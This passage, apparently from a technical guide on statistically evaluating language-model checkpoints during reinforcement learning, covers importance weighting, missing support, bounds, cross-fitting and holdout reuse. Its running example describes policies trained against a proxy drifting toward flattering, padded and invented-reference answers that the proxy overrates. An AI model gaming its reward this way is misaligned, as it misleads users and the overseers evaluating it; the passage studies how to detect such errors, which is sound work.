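A training step needs a gradient that points in a useful direction. If a method makes every gradient 20% too small, a higher learning rate compensates, and the optimiser can correct other mistakes on the next batch of answers. But if a rectifier is 20% too small, the estimate of quality is wrong.

For answers with above-average rewards, Shen and colleagues' method replaces the weight w with w² × exp(3(1 − w)), which almost eliminates large weights. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, training with this method and data from several updates earlier reached an average accuracy of 70.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for the best alternative. But applied to the rectifier in the three-kinds example, the same function would cut the weight of a flattering answer from 6 to about 0.00001, and the quality estimate would be 0.715, further from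 the true 0.644 than the stale estimate of 0.70.

Some training methods work better without the importance ratio. Song and colleagues found that dropping it made training more stable and improved final performance, because its noise did more harm than the bias it corrected. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested this more directly in GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt. In GRPO, the ratio multiplies the gradient to correct for slightly old data and also determines when clipping blocks an update that would move the policy too far.

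Zhang and colleagues removed the ratio's two functions, correction and clipping, one at a time while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, with two updates per batch of answers. Training became unstable without clipping, but it stayed stable without the correction and improved only slightly less. Removing the correction was also harmless in three related algorithms. The researchers then replaced the ratio with a rule that skips answers to which the current policy already gives a very high probability. This matched GRPO's performance and cut training time by about 18%, because it didn't require computing probabilities under the old policy.

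Leaving out the ratios changes little only if the data is nearly current. With two to four updates per batch, most ratios are close to 1. Li and colleagues tested much older data by sampling from the initial model for all 40 steps. On the model with 0.6 billion parameters, training without the ratios reached a final test accuracy of 0.2%, compared with 20.9% with clipped ratios and 46.5% when the data was always current.

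Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing the correction biases the gradient, and they describe their claim as "empirical rather than statistical". They judged success by whether the trained model scored well on new answers, which can happen even when the gradient is biased. An evaluator who drops the ratio is using the stale rectifier again, often with labels that are hundreds of updates old, and no later step corrects the estimate.

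## When the policy produces outputs that no label covers

Likelihood ratios can give old labels more weight, but they can't make up for having no labels on a new kind of answer. Suppose that by checkpoint 2 the policy has started citing invented references. Checkpoint 0 almost never did this, so none of the 400 old labels is on such an answer. The proxy gives these answers an average score of 0.90, while raters, who look up the references, give them about 0.53.

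| Kind of answer | Share at checkpoint 0 | Share at checkpoint 2 | Weight | Mean proxy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Padded | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| Flattering | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Fake-reference | 0.00001 | 0.15 | 15,000 | 0.37 |

The mean proxy score is 0.80 and true quality is 0.68, as before. The old labels give a weighted rectifier of 0.35 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.064, which makes the estimate 0.736. Dividing by the sum of the weights raises the rectifier to 0.075 and lowers the estimate to 0.725. Both estimates are closer to true quality than the stale estimate of 0.78, but an interval of ±0.035 around the second would contain true quality only about 30% of the time.

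Using the unnormalised weights amounts to assuming that the proxy is right on average about fake-reference answers. Self-normalising amounts to assuming that it overrates them by 0.075, the average for the other kinds of answer. Both assumptions understate the real figure, 0.37, and training against the proxy makes an error in this direction likely.

### Overlap on paper and overlap in a sample

A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax, which never returns exactly zero. Unless the generator discards unlikely tokens, checkpoint 0 could therefore have produced any output that checkpoint 2 produces, so the overlap condition holds and the unnormalised weighted estimate is unbiased.

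With 400 labels, this guarantee helps very little. The chance that any of them covers a fake-reference answer is 0.4%. In the other 99.6% of samples, the estimate centres on 0.736. When one label does cover such an answer, its weight of 15,000 pushes the estimate to about −13, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average over all samples is 0.68, but no single sample gives an estimate near that. Self-normalising would keep the estimate on the scale, but that one label would carry 98% of the total weight.

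If no label covers a certain kind of output, that is also weak evidence that the kind was rare when the labels were collected. If a random sample of 400 labeled outputs includes none of that kind, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its share was below 0.75%. A kind with a share of 0.5% could have been missing from the sample and since grown thirtyfold, to 15% of outputs.

The outputs of real policies rarely fall into distinct kinds, but the same thing happens with continuous weights. If the weights are log-normal and the policy has moved by 1 nat, about 7% of the current policy's probability lies on outputs with larger weights than any in a typical sample of 400. At 3 nats, the figure is 32%.

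An extreme shift can make the weighted correction negligible. This happened when Xiang and colleagues simulated a large shift with 1,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled points, because nearly all the density ratios at the labelled points were close to zero. In the running example, an evaluator with a negligible correction would report the raw proxy average of 0.80.

### The bias from missing support

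This problem arose earlier in research on recommender systems and advertising. A shop that has never shown a product to a certain kind of customer has no record of how those customers respond to it. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) call showing the product to those customers an unsupported choice. They prove that a weighted estimate of average reward is too low by exactly the reward the new policy would earn from unsupported choices.

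A weighted rectifier averages the proxy error, so it is too small by the share of outputs that no label covers times the mean proxy error on those outputs. Here that is 0.15 × 0.373 = 0.056, the whole gap between 0.736 and 0.68. More labels from checkpoint 0 would close the gap only if there were enough of them to include fake-reference answers.

An identity from Sachdeva and colleagues explains why weights that average well below 1 can signal poor overlap:

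expected average weight on the old outputs + uncovered share = 1

In the example, the old labels' weights average about 0.85, because the other 15% of checkpoint 2's probability is on outputs that no label covers. With 400 labels, this average has a standard error of 0.053, so it is nearly three standard errors below 1. The evaluator has to compute the average before normalising the weights, since normalising sets it to 1 however much probability is uncovered.

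The identity strictly applies only when the old policy gave the uncovered outputs zero probability. If their probabilities were tiny but positive, the expected average weight is 1, but the weights in most samples still average about 0.85. A low average may also reflect wrong ratios, so it does not measure the uncovered share.

Combining weights with a model of the reward does not avoid the problem. Tamano (2025) notes in *DOLCE* that the bias of such doubly robust estimators depends on the reward model's error on the unsupported choices. The weighted prediction-powered estimator has this form, with the proxy as the reward model. *DOLCE* computes the weights from earlier information about each user, because the old and new policies may overlap given that information even if they don't overlap given the current information. It also requires that, for a given choice and earlier information,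 the reward model's error not depend on the current information. An evaluator with single, unrelated prompts has no earlier information to use.

### A limit on precision

*Causal Judge Evaluation* gives a lower limit on the standard error of any estimate based on likelihood-ratio weights. Choose any region of outputs. Let α be its share under the current policy, β its share under the old one, and n the number of old labels. Then

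standard error ≥ σ × α / √(β × n) × √(1 + χ²)

Here σ is the smallest standard deviation of repeated ratings of one output in the region, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions within the region. A better proxy cannot lower this limit, because each output's score is fixed and subtracting it from the ratings leaves their disagreement unchanged.

Suppose fake-reference answers had been less rare at checkpoint 0, at 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that repeated ratings of one answer have a standard deviation of 0.20. Even if χ² is zero, the standard error is at least 0.20 × 0.15 / √0.4 = 0.047, more than four times what the evaluator would report for the stale estimate. Lowering this minimum to 0.01 would take 9,000 labels from checkpoint 0, about nine of them on fake-reference answers. The evaluator could instead request labels for nine fake-reference answers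 from checkpoint 2.

Landesberg and Narayan pair the two parts of the formula with two diagnostics:

- **Target-typicality coverage** corresponds to β. The evaluator computes how improbable the current policy finds each of its own answers, as an average per token, and notes the level that 90% of them stay below. The coverage is the share of old answers that also stay below it. They advise against relying on old data if it is under 70%, a threshold set for about 5,000 prompts and differences of about 0.02.
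- **Bhattacharyya affinity** compares the old and new distributions of judge scores. The evaluator sorts scores into bins, multiplies the old and new shares in each bin, takes the square root and adds up the results. Identical distributions give 1, and the recommended minimum is 0.85.

### What happened on the benchmark

The earlier benchmark, with its base model and four other policies, shows how badly whole-answer weights can perform. The last column gives only the formula's coverage term, α/√β, calculated from the reported coverage with α = 0.9.

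| Policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Typicality coverage | Inflation of the standard error | Part due to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26% | 99% | 80% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| New system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | 60.5 | 1.3 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | 23.8 | 2.1 |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | 37.6 | 1.8 |

For the larger model, the raw weights spanned 130 orders of magnitude. Estimates based on them ranked pairs of policies correctly 38% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stabilising the weights by judge score raised this to 47%.

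Landesberg and Narayan blame the precision problem on both poor coverage and unreliable log-probabilities, and say they cannot cleanly separate the two. Their figures suggest that coverage, as they measure it, was the smaller cause. It accounts for a factor of about 2 at most, so most of the inflation must come from mismatch within the typical region. Of the three policies that really differed from the base, the one with the new system prompt had the best coverage and the worst inflation.

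The stabilised weights probably failed for a simpler reason. An effective sample size of 95% means the weights have a standard deviation of only about 0.22, so reweighting can move an average by at most 0.22 standard deviations of whatever is being averaged. The estimate for every policy therefore stays close to the base model's. This would also explain why the stabilised estimates had a typical error of only 0.025, nearly as good as the 0.022 from fresh outputs. The 0.025 figure leaves out the unhelpful policy, and the other policies were of similar quality, so giving them nearly the same estimate was accurate but useless for ranking them.

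Scoring fresh outputs with the calibrated judge ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly. A doubly robust estimator, which added the weighted old data to fresh outputs, ordered 94.1% correctly. Its intervals were also worse on a score that penalises both width and missing the true value (0.140, compared with 0.057 for fresh outputs alone; lower is better). With unstabilised weights, a doubly robust estimator ordered only 78% of pairs correctly.

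A simulation in *Causal Judge Evaluation* used exact probabilities, so software error cannot explain its results. Sequences of 25 to 400 tokens came from an old policy, and the new policy was a tilted version of it. For medium and large shifts, typicality coverage fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400. The typical error of the weighted estimate grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while estimates from fresh outputs had an error of about 0.01 at every length.

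In that simulation, however, the quality of a sequence depended only on its first token. Weights based on that token alone would have been unbiased and stable at any length, because the first tokens overlapped even though whole sequences did not. An evaluator who knew which features of an answer determine the proxy's error could reuse many old labels in the same way. Training against the proxy makes those features hard to identify, because they may be ones that no labelled answer has.

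### Finding the uncovered outputs

The running example would pass almost every standard check. The effective sample size is 158 out of 400 (39%), above the 30% that *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends and slightly higher than at checkpoint 1. A score of 0.90 is well within the labelled range. If scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.40, the affinity between the two score distributions is 0.97. Only the average weight of 0.85 indicates that something is missing.

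Typicality coverage could also be close to 90%, because it measures how many old answers are typical of the current policy, and plain, padded and flattering answers all still are. The evaluator instead needs to know how many current answers are unlike anything labelled, which requires starting from the current outputs.

One way to find outputs that no label covers is to compute each output's likelihood ratio, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under checkpoint 0, and flag those with a ratio larger than any among the labelled outputs. The ratio should be for the whole answer, not a per-token average. If an invented reference adds 10 nats to the negative log-probability of a 300-token answer under checkpoint 0, the answer becomes about 22,000 times less probable, but the average per token rises by only 0.03 nats, which is easy to miss. This method can also flag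 changes that don't affect the proxy's error, such as a new opening phrase.

Embeddings produce fewer such alarms. The evaluator measures the distance from each current output to the nearest labelled one and flags distances that are unusually large compared with those among the labelled outputs. But an answer with an invented reference may lie next to one with a real reference, so this check can miss it. The embedding-based weights of Xiang and colleagues also depend on overlap, because every current output is matched to its nearest labelled neighbour, however poor the match. The estimate is 0.706 if fake-reference answers lie nearest to flattering ones and 0.736 if they lie nearest to plain ones.

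Reading a random sample of current outputs also helps. A sample of 20 would include at least one fake-reference answer 96% of the time, but the reader would have to check the reference to notice the problem. Random fresh labels are the most reliable method because nobody has to know what to look for. About 15 of every 100 would be on fake-reference answers, and the large errors would stand out.

### Bounds instead of an estimate

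If the evaluator can't collect new labels, they can still report a range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) splits the average into a part that the labels cover, which it estimates with weights as usual, and an uncovered part, which it only bounds.

In the example, the covered answers contribute 0.665 to the mean proxy score and 0.064 to the mean error, so they contribute 0.601 to mean quality. The rating scale runs from 0 to 1, so the other 15% of answers contribute between 0 and 0.15. True mean quality is therefore between 0.601 and 0.751. These limits are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. Their width equals the uncovered share, and more old labels cannot narrow them. Extending each end by 1.645 standard errors to account for sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.78.

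Extra assumptions narrow the range. If the evaluator is confident that the proxy doesn't underrate fake-reference answers on average, their average quality is at most 0.90 and the upper bound falls to 0.736. The unnormalised weighted estimate is then the upper bound rather than a central estimate.

Khan and colleagues focus on smoothness, the assumption that the average outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between cases. For language models, the distance could be between embeddings. Suppose each fake-reference answer is 0.3 away from a labelled region with an average rating of 0.80. With L = 1, the average quality of these answers must be at least 0.50, and the bounds on the overall average become 0.676 to 0.751. With L = 0.5, the bounds narrow to 0.699 to 0.744, but they exclude the true value of 0.68.

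Khan and colleagues' test on a news site shows how much assuming smoothness can narrow the bounds when the assumption holds. They used an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen articles at random. They kept only the visits consistent with a more selective policy, then estimated the click rates of policies with 4% to 17% of cases uncovered. With L = 1, their bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than Manski bounds. A model that simply extrapolated into the uncovered region overestimated the click rate.

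The data can show that L is too small but never that it is large enough, because quality may change faster where there are no labels. The bounds also tend to be loose for text embeddings, which usually have hundreds of dimensions or more, because points in high-dimensional spaces tend to be far apart. Khan and colleagues suggest working out which assumption a decision needs and judging whether it is plausible, rather than committing to one L in advance. For instance, if release requires a quality of 0.65, answers with fake references need an average rating of at least 0.33. An evaluator may be able to judge whether that is plausible after reading a few of them.

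### Choosing a response

Targeted labels, collected only for the new kind of output, are the best response when the evaluator can recognise that kind. About 1,500 of the 10,000 scored outputs at checkpoint 2 are fake-reference answers. If raters label a random 30 of these and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.40, this group adds a standard error of 0.15 × 0.40 / √30 = 0.011. Combined with the weighted old labels for the other kinds, the estimate is 0.68 ± 0.04, about as precise as one from fresh labels on 100 random outputs.

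*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) divides the work in the same way to find good policies. Its algorithm reuses old data for well-covered choices and collects new data only on the rest. In the paper's analysis, the loss from errors in the old-data estimates grows in proportion to how often the algorithm relies on them, while the loss from learning on new data grows only with the square root of the number of trials. Old data therefore saves effort only if the estimates from it are already accurate.

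For an evaluator, the weights for the other 85% of outputs must still work, and they often don't after the policy has moved several nats. The sorting also has to be good. If it catches only two thirds of the fake-reference answers and the weighted old labels contain nothing like the rest, the estimate will be about 0.02 too high. Random fresh labels avoid both problems, so at least part of any new batch should be random.

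**Restricting the claim** means reporting quality only for covered outputs. In the example, this gives 0.601/0.85, or about 0.71, for the 85% of answers that are covered. The figure is correct for those answers but higher than overall quality, because the omitted answers are worse than average. A learning curve made of such figures could keep rising while overall quality fell, as more of the bad answers were left out. Each figure should therefore be reported with the uncovered share.

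The restricted figure would describe a deployed system that rejects uncovered answers and samples again, provided the uncovered share is similar on every prompt. Sachdeva and colleagues tested the equivalent for learned policies on image classification and credit-card data, and it performed poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best choices. This approach also requires running the old policy on every new case, and after several rounds of training it requires running all the old policies.

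**Constraining the policy** performed better in those experiments. Sachdeva and colleagues limited the probability that a learned policy could give to unsupported choices, which they estimated from the average weight. This worked well on both datasets. Unlike methods that extrapolate rewards with a model, it did not perform worse when the model was poor. They recommend it for practical use.

The closest equivalent in language-model training is the KL penalty, but it has to be strict. Raising the share of fake-reference answers from 1 in 100,000 to 15% adds only 1.3 nats of KL if nothing else about the policy changes. A limit of 0.1 nats would keep that share to about 1.6%, but would also block good answers of kinds that the starting policy rarely wrote. The people running the training have to set the limit, so it doesn't help an evaluator who receives a finished checkpoint.

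**Making no claim** is the right response when the bounds are too wide to support a decision and nobody can collect labels, for example because the checkpoint and its outputs no longer exist. When too many outputs score outside the labelled range and the calibration curve is flat there, *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports only rankings and bounds, and recommends collecting labels for outputs with those scores.

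That rule would not catch the fake-reference answers, because their scores are in range. The old labels also may not be enough to rank checkpoints. Checkpoint 1's true quality is 0.644, which is within checkpoint 2's bounds of 0.60 to 0.75, so the policy could have improved or gotten worse between the two.

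## Labels that have already shaped the proxy or the policy

Even with correct likelihood ratios and good overlap, an estimate can be invalid if its labels have already influenced the proxy or the policy. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the proxy to be independent of the labelled and unlabelled data, and the proof for reweighting also treats the current policy as fixed. A training loop can easily break both conditions. For example, engineers may refit the reward model on the latest human labels and train the policy against it, after which an evaluator uses the same labels in the rectifier.

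### A proxy that has seen its test labels

Like the calibration curves described earlier, a fitted proxy has smaller errors on the labels used to fit it than on new ones. Suppose engineers fit a proxy to 400 labels from checkpoint 0, and its mean error is 0.005 on those labels but 0.02 on new outputs of the same policy. If the mean score is 0.62, subtracting the mean error on those labels gives an estimate of 0.615, but the true value is 0.60. If fitting also cuts the standard deviation of the errors on those labels from 0.20 to 0.15, the evaluator reports an interval of ±0.017 instead of ±0.021. Assuming the estimate still varies as much as before, that interval contains the true value only about 56% of the time.

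The harm depends on how flexible the proxy is and how much of its training data the evaluator reuses. A straight line has only two parameters, so it can fit very little of the noise in 400 labels, while a large model can fit much more.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, used house prices to study what happens when a predictive model's training data includes the labels used for estimation. They estimated regression coefficients from 1,000 labels and trained the model on those labels plus varying numbers of others. With 23,000 others, nominal 90% intervals contained the true coefficients 92% to 93% of the time. With only 1,000 others, coverage was about 50% for three of the four coefficients, and the intervals were about a third as wide as those from labels alone. When they trained the model only on the other labels, coverage stayed near 90%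 throughout.

A few hundred evaluation labels mixed into 100,000 reward-model comparisons may therefore do little harm at this stage. A calibration model fitted only to the evaluation labels is more dangerous. So is a judge prompt that someone rewrites until the judge's scores match those labels, because rewriting the prompt also fits the proxy to them.

### Why correct weights leave a bias

Fitting the proxy to the labels hides both underrating and overrating, so fitting alone does not favour one direction. Training the policy against the fitted proxy shifts the balance towards hidden overrating, because it selects outputs whose labels happened to be too high.

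Suppose checkpoint 0 writes answers in 20 equally common styles, each with a true average quality of 0.60. Raters label 20 answers in each style, and the labels have a standard deviation of 0.40. The proxy gives every answer the average label for its style. These averages have a standard error of 0.089, so the highest of the 20 is expected to be about 0.77. Training then produces a policy that writes only in the style with the highest average.

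The likelihood ratios are 20 for the winning style and 0 for the others. They average 1 over the old labels, so they pass the check on the average weight. The 20 labels for the winning style average 0.77, which is also the proxy's score, so the weighted rectifier is zero and the estimate is 0.77, even though the policy's true quality is still 0.60.

The proof that reweighting is unbiased holds the policy fixed while averaging over all the label sets that raters might have produced. It fails here because a different set of labels would have produced a different policy. According to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026), an unbiased weighted estimate requires that the old policy's probabilities be known and that the new policy be statistically independent of the old data.

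This bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so adding labels reduces it slowly. With 4,000 labels in the example, the estimate would still be about 0.05 too high.

### Testing with a second reward model

Anthropic measured this kind of overfitting in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The researchers split their comparison data in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained policies against one model and also scored them with the other. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave the higher score. Larger reward models were more robust.

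Best-of-n selection can produce the same gap much sooner. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) introduced a version of the test with two models fitted to separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) repeated it on two datasets. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the gap was small and appeared only at high n. On SHP, another preference dataset, it was pronounced from about n = 4.

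The gap between two reward models measures only the error caused by the particular labels each one saw. If both overrate padded answers, the gap can be small even though both are wrong, and the Anthropic paper warns that the two models may share failures. A second reward model is therefore an easy way to detect some errors, but it cannot replace a rectifier.

Bastani and colleagues show how large the shared error can be. They simulated assigning refugees to cities, using data in which no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. A published method that uses a predictive model to both choose and evaluate the assignment produced estimated gains of around 60%. They also prove that fitting the evaluation model to separate data doesn't solve the problem in general. Regularisation, which keeps a model from overfitting, biases the assignment and evaluation models in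 similar ways where data are scarce, and optimisation can exploit that bias.

### What cross-fitting protects

The simplest remedy is to keep some labels out of training, but this leaves fewer for each purpose. If engineers use 200 of the 400 labels to fit the proxy and the evaluator uses the other 200 for the rectifier, the interval in the running example widens from ±0.021 to ±0.029, and the proxy may also get worse.

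Cross-fitting, which appeared earlier as a precaution for calibration curves, avoids most of this cost. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the labelled outputs at random into K groups, usually 5 or 10.
2. For each group, fit a proxy to the labels in all the other groups.
3. Score the N unlabelled outputs with all K proxies and average the scores.
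4. Score each labelled output with the one proxy that did not see its label, and compute the error.
5. Subtract the mean of these errors from the average score.

The estimate is unbiased because each label's error is computed with a proxy that was not trained on that label. The usual interval also requires the K proxies to give similar predictions, which most stable fitting methods should do in large samples. Under that condition, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that the variance formula for a fixed proxy still applies, with the average of the K proxies replacing the fixed proxy.

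When deforestation in the Amazon was estimated from satellite images and 319 to 957 labels, cross-fitting gave narrower confidence intervals than splitting the labels once. Fitting one model to all the labels and then reusing them to compute the intervals made the intervals narrower still, but they contained the true deforestation rate too rarely. This problem was moderate and shrank as the number of labels grew.

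Cross-fitting requires the evaluator to fit K proxies, and Zrnic and Candès fit additional ones to estimate the variance (30 in their simulations). This takes little compute for a calibration curve but a lot for a large reward model. Song and colleagues found that with weak predictors, cross-fitted intervals could be wider than those from labels alone. They also warn that every choice in building the proxy, including feature selection and tuning, must use only the training groups.

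Cross-fitting works when the policy is independent of the labels. If raters label outputs of checkpoint 2 after its training has finished, the evaluator can safely use those labels to fit a new proxy and, with cross-fitting, to estimate checkpoint 2's quality. But cross-fitting does not help if the labels have already influenced the policy, because refitting the proxy without a label does not undo that label's effect on the policy. The example with 20 styles shows the difference:

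| Method | Average estimate (true quality 0.60) |
|---|---|
| All 400 old labels, weighted | 0.77 ± 0.18 |
| The same, with a cross-fitted proxy | 0.77 ± 0.18 |
| 200 labels for training, 200 reserved and weighted | 0.60 ± 0.25 |
| 100 fresh labels | 0.60 ± 0.08 |

The reserved labels remove the bias, but only about ten of them are for responses in the winning style. Because the labels are old, using them also requires good overlap and correct weights.

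Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, found the same limit in rules for choosing whom to treat on a fixed budget. When the rule had been fitted to the evaluation data, cross-fitting only the outcome model made the estimates more optimistic than no cross-fitting. Fitting each group's rule only on the other groups' data reduced the bias by 58% to 92% across eight settings.

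For a language model, the second approach requires K complete training runs, each evaluated on labels it never used. Even then, the result describes the average policy trained on part of the labels, rather than the single policy, trained on all of them, that the developer wants to release.

### Choosing the best of several checkpoints

Choosing a checkpoint by its estimate also makes the policy depend on the labels, even if training used none of them. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. With ten equally good checkpoints and independent estimates that each have a standard error of 0.01, it is too high by about 0.015 on average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

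The winner's ordinary 95% interval contains its true quality only about 78% of the time. A Bonferroni correction, which widens all ten intervals from ±0.020 to ±0.028, restores coverage to at least 95%, but the estimate at the centre is still too high.

The size of the error depends on three things:

- **The number of candidates.** Choosing among ten checkpoints from each of eight runs makes 80 candidates and raises the error to about 0.024. Discarded runs count too.
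- **How much the estimates vary together.** If labelling the same prompts at every checkpoint gives the estimates a correlation of 0.75, the error halves.
- **How far ahead the best checkpoint is.** If one is truly better than the other nine by 0.03, the error falls below 0.004.

Stopping a run when the estimated quality peaks is also a choice of checkpoint, so the same error affects the reported peak.

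If each of the ten estimates took 400 labels, collecting another 400 on the chosen checkpoint, the remedy given earlier, adds only 10% to the labelling budget. The evaluator should discard that checkpoint's first estimate, because averaging it with the new one would keep half of its error. Choosing by proxy score alone does not bias a rectifier that uses labels collected afterwards, and the evaluator can easily score a new batch of outputs to replace the ones that influenced the choice.

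### How often a reserved set can be consulted

A reserved set of labels stops being independent once developers use its results to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 attributes unrelated to its label. An analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out cases was over 63%, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new cases. Cross-validation and the bootstrap would not have prevented this.

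Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what each query reveals about the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to estimate.
2. The algorithm compares its average on the training data with its average on the held-out data.
3. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the algorithm returns the training average.
4. Otherwise it returns the held-out average plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
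5. When the budget runs out, it answers no more queries.

The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of queries that overfit the training data grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

Most human label sets are too small for the formal guarantee. The paper's formula requires more than four million held-out labels to ensure with 95% confidence that 20 answers are all within 0.05 of the truth, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the formula's constants for direct use, and their experiment used a looser threshold of 0.04. But that threshold still allows an error of up to 0.04, which is twice the half-width of the intervals in the running example.

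Giving developers very short answers, a simpler method from the same paper, suits small label sets better. Suppose someone outside the training team keeps the reserved labels, answers only "pass" or "fail", and retires the set at the third failure. By the 20th check, the team has seen 19 answers with at most two failures, so there are 191 possible sequences of answers. If the estimate for a checkpoint chosen in advance has probability p of being too high by more than some margin, the probability for a checkpoint chosen using those answers is at most 191p.

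Keeping that probability below 2.5% requires a margin of 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the team needs about three and a half times as many labels to keep the margin the same width. If the team instead saw each result to two decimal places, there would be up to 10³⁸ possible sequences, and the bound would guarantee nothing. The overfitting might still be small, but the team couldn't use the bound to show that.

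### Estimating first and training afterwards

Human labels are too expensive for most developers to keep out of training forever. They can use each label for both purposes if the estimate comes first:

1. Freeze the checkpoint and the proxy.
2. Draw the outputs, collect the labels and record the estimate.
3. Release the labels for refitting the proxy and training the next policy.

Using the labels for the estimate before releasing them for training requires no extra labels. The estimate is valid because the proxy and the policy were both fixed before the labels existed. Once released, the labels can no longer serve as independent evidence about later checkpoints, however accurate the likelihood ratios are, so the next checkpoint gets fresh labels.

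Reusing prompts across checkpoints can also bias the estimate. If labels on those prompts enter training, later policies may improve more on them than on other prompts, and even fresh labels on them would then overstate quality for new users. The evaluator can either keep a fixed set of prompts and all its labels out of training or draw new prompts for each checkpoint. For the final claim about a model, the prompts should be new, and raters should label the outputs only after the developer has chosen the checkpoint.

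No statistical test can confirm that a proxy is independent of a set of labels, so Song and colleagues recommend documenting where the predictive model came from and what data went into it. For a reward model trained in-house, a log of which labels entered which version is enough. A commercial judge is harder to check, because its training data are usually secret and may include any label set that was already public. Labels collected after the judge's release avoid that problem, as long as the provider hasn't updated the judge since.

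## Mixing old and fresh labels when some bias is acceptable

Partway through a training run, an evaluator often has many old labels and only a few fresh ones. The old labels give a precise but biased rectifier, and the fresh ones give an unbiased but noisy one. If the evaluator can accept some bias, a weighted average of the two can be more accurate than either.

### The best weight

Let w be the weight on the fresh rectifier and 1 − w the weight on the stale one. Write b for the bias of the stale rectifier, which is the change in the mean proxy error since labelling, and v_new and v_old for the two variances. The expected squared error of the mix is

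w² × v_new + (1 − w)² × (b² + v_old)

It is smallest when w × v_new equals (1 − w) × (b² + v_old), which gives

w = (b² + v_old) / (b² + v_old + v_new)

*Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) derives the same weight for companies that want to use old A/B tests to make the estimate from a new one more precise. It proves that the best mix has a smaller expected squared error than an estimate from the new data alone, however large the bias.

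The table applies the formula to 50 fresh and 400 old labels when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.20. It shows typical (root-mean-square) errors and leaves out the small noise in the mean proxy score.

| True bias b | Best weight on fresh | Fresh only | Stale only | Best mix | Mix with b estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
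| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.028 | 0.051 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.028 | 0.100 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

In the best mix, n old labels add as much precision as

1 / (1/n + b²/σ²)

extra fresh labels, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. At b = 0.02, the 400 old labels are worth 80 fresh ones. At b = 0.10, the running example's figure for checkpoint 2, they are worth four, and a million old labels would also be worth four.

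### Estimating the bias from the same labels

The evaluator doesn't know the bias b. The obvious estimate is the difference between the two rectifiers, but with 50 fresh labels its standard error is 0.03. If the true bias is 0.02, the estimate could easily be 0, which would put a weight of 0.11 on the fresh labels, or 0.08, which would put a weight of 0.89 on them. The last column of the table shows that mixing with an estimated bias still helps when the true bias is small, but does slightly worse than discarding the old labels when the true bias is 0.05 or more.

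The usual 95% interval, which treats the estimated weight as fixed and ignores the bias, also fails. At b = 0.05, it contains the true value only about 73% of the time. Knowing the best weight would not fix this, because the best mix is still biased. At b = 0.02, its bias is 0.012, about equal to its standard error, so the usual interval contains the true value about 83% of the time.

Statisticians have looked for smoother rules than pooling only when a test finds no difference. *Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2023) compares such rules with an oracle rule that uses the true size of the bias. The paper's soft-thresholding rule uses the precise but possibly biased estimate when it is close to the unbiased one. Otherwise it moves the unbiased estimate a fixed distance towards the precise one. In the main example, on newspapers and voter turnout, the soft-thresholding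 rule's mean squared error was at most 46% above the oracle's, while the test-based rule's was up to 118% above. When the bias was large, the soft-thresholding rule still did somewhat worse than the unbiased estimate alone.

### Intervals that allow for bias

No method can use the old labels to get a shorter valid interval without some outside knowledge of their bias. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) cites this result for medical trials combined with observational data, so it uses a weaker guarantee, in which coverage holds only on average over repetitions of the whole data-generating process. In a training run, intervals with this guarantee could still fail at the few checkpoints where the proxy error had changed most.

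If the evaluator can set a limit on b beforehand, a simple valid interval adds the worst possible bias to the usual half-width, as *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) does:

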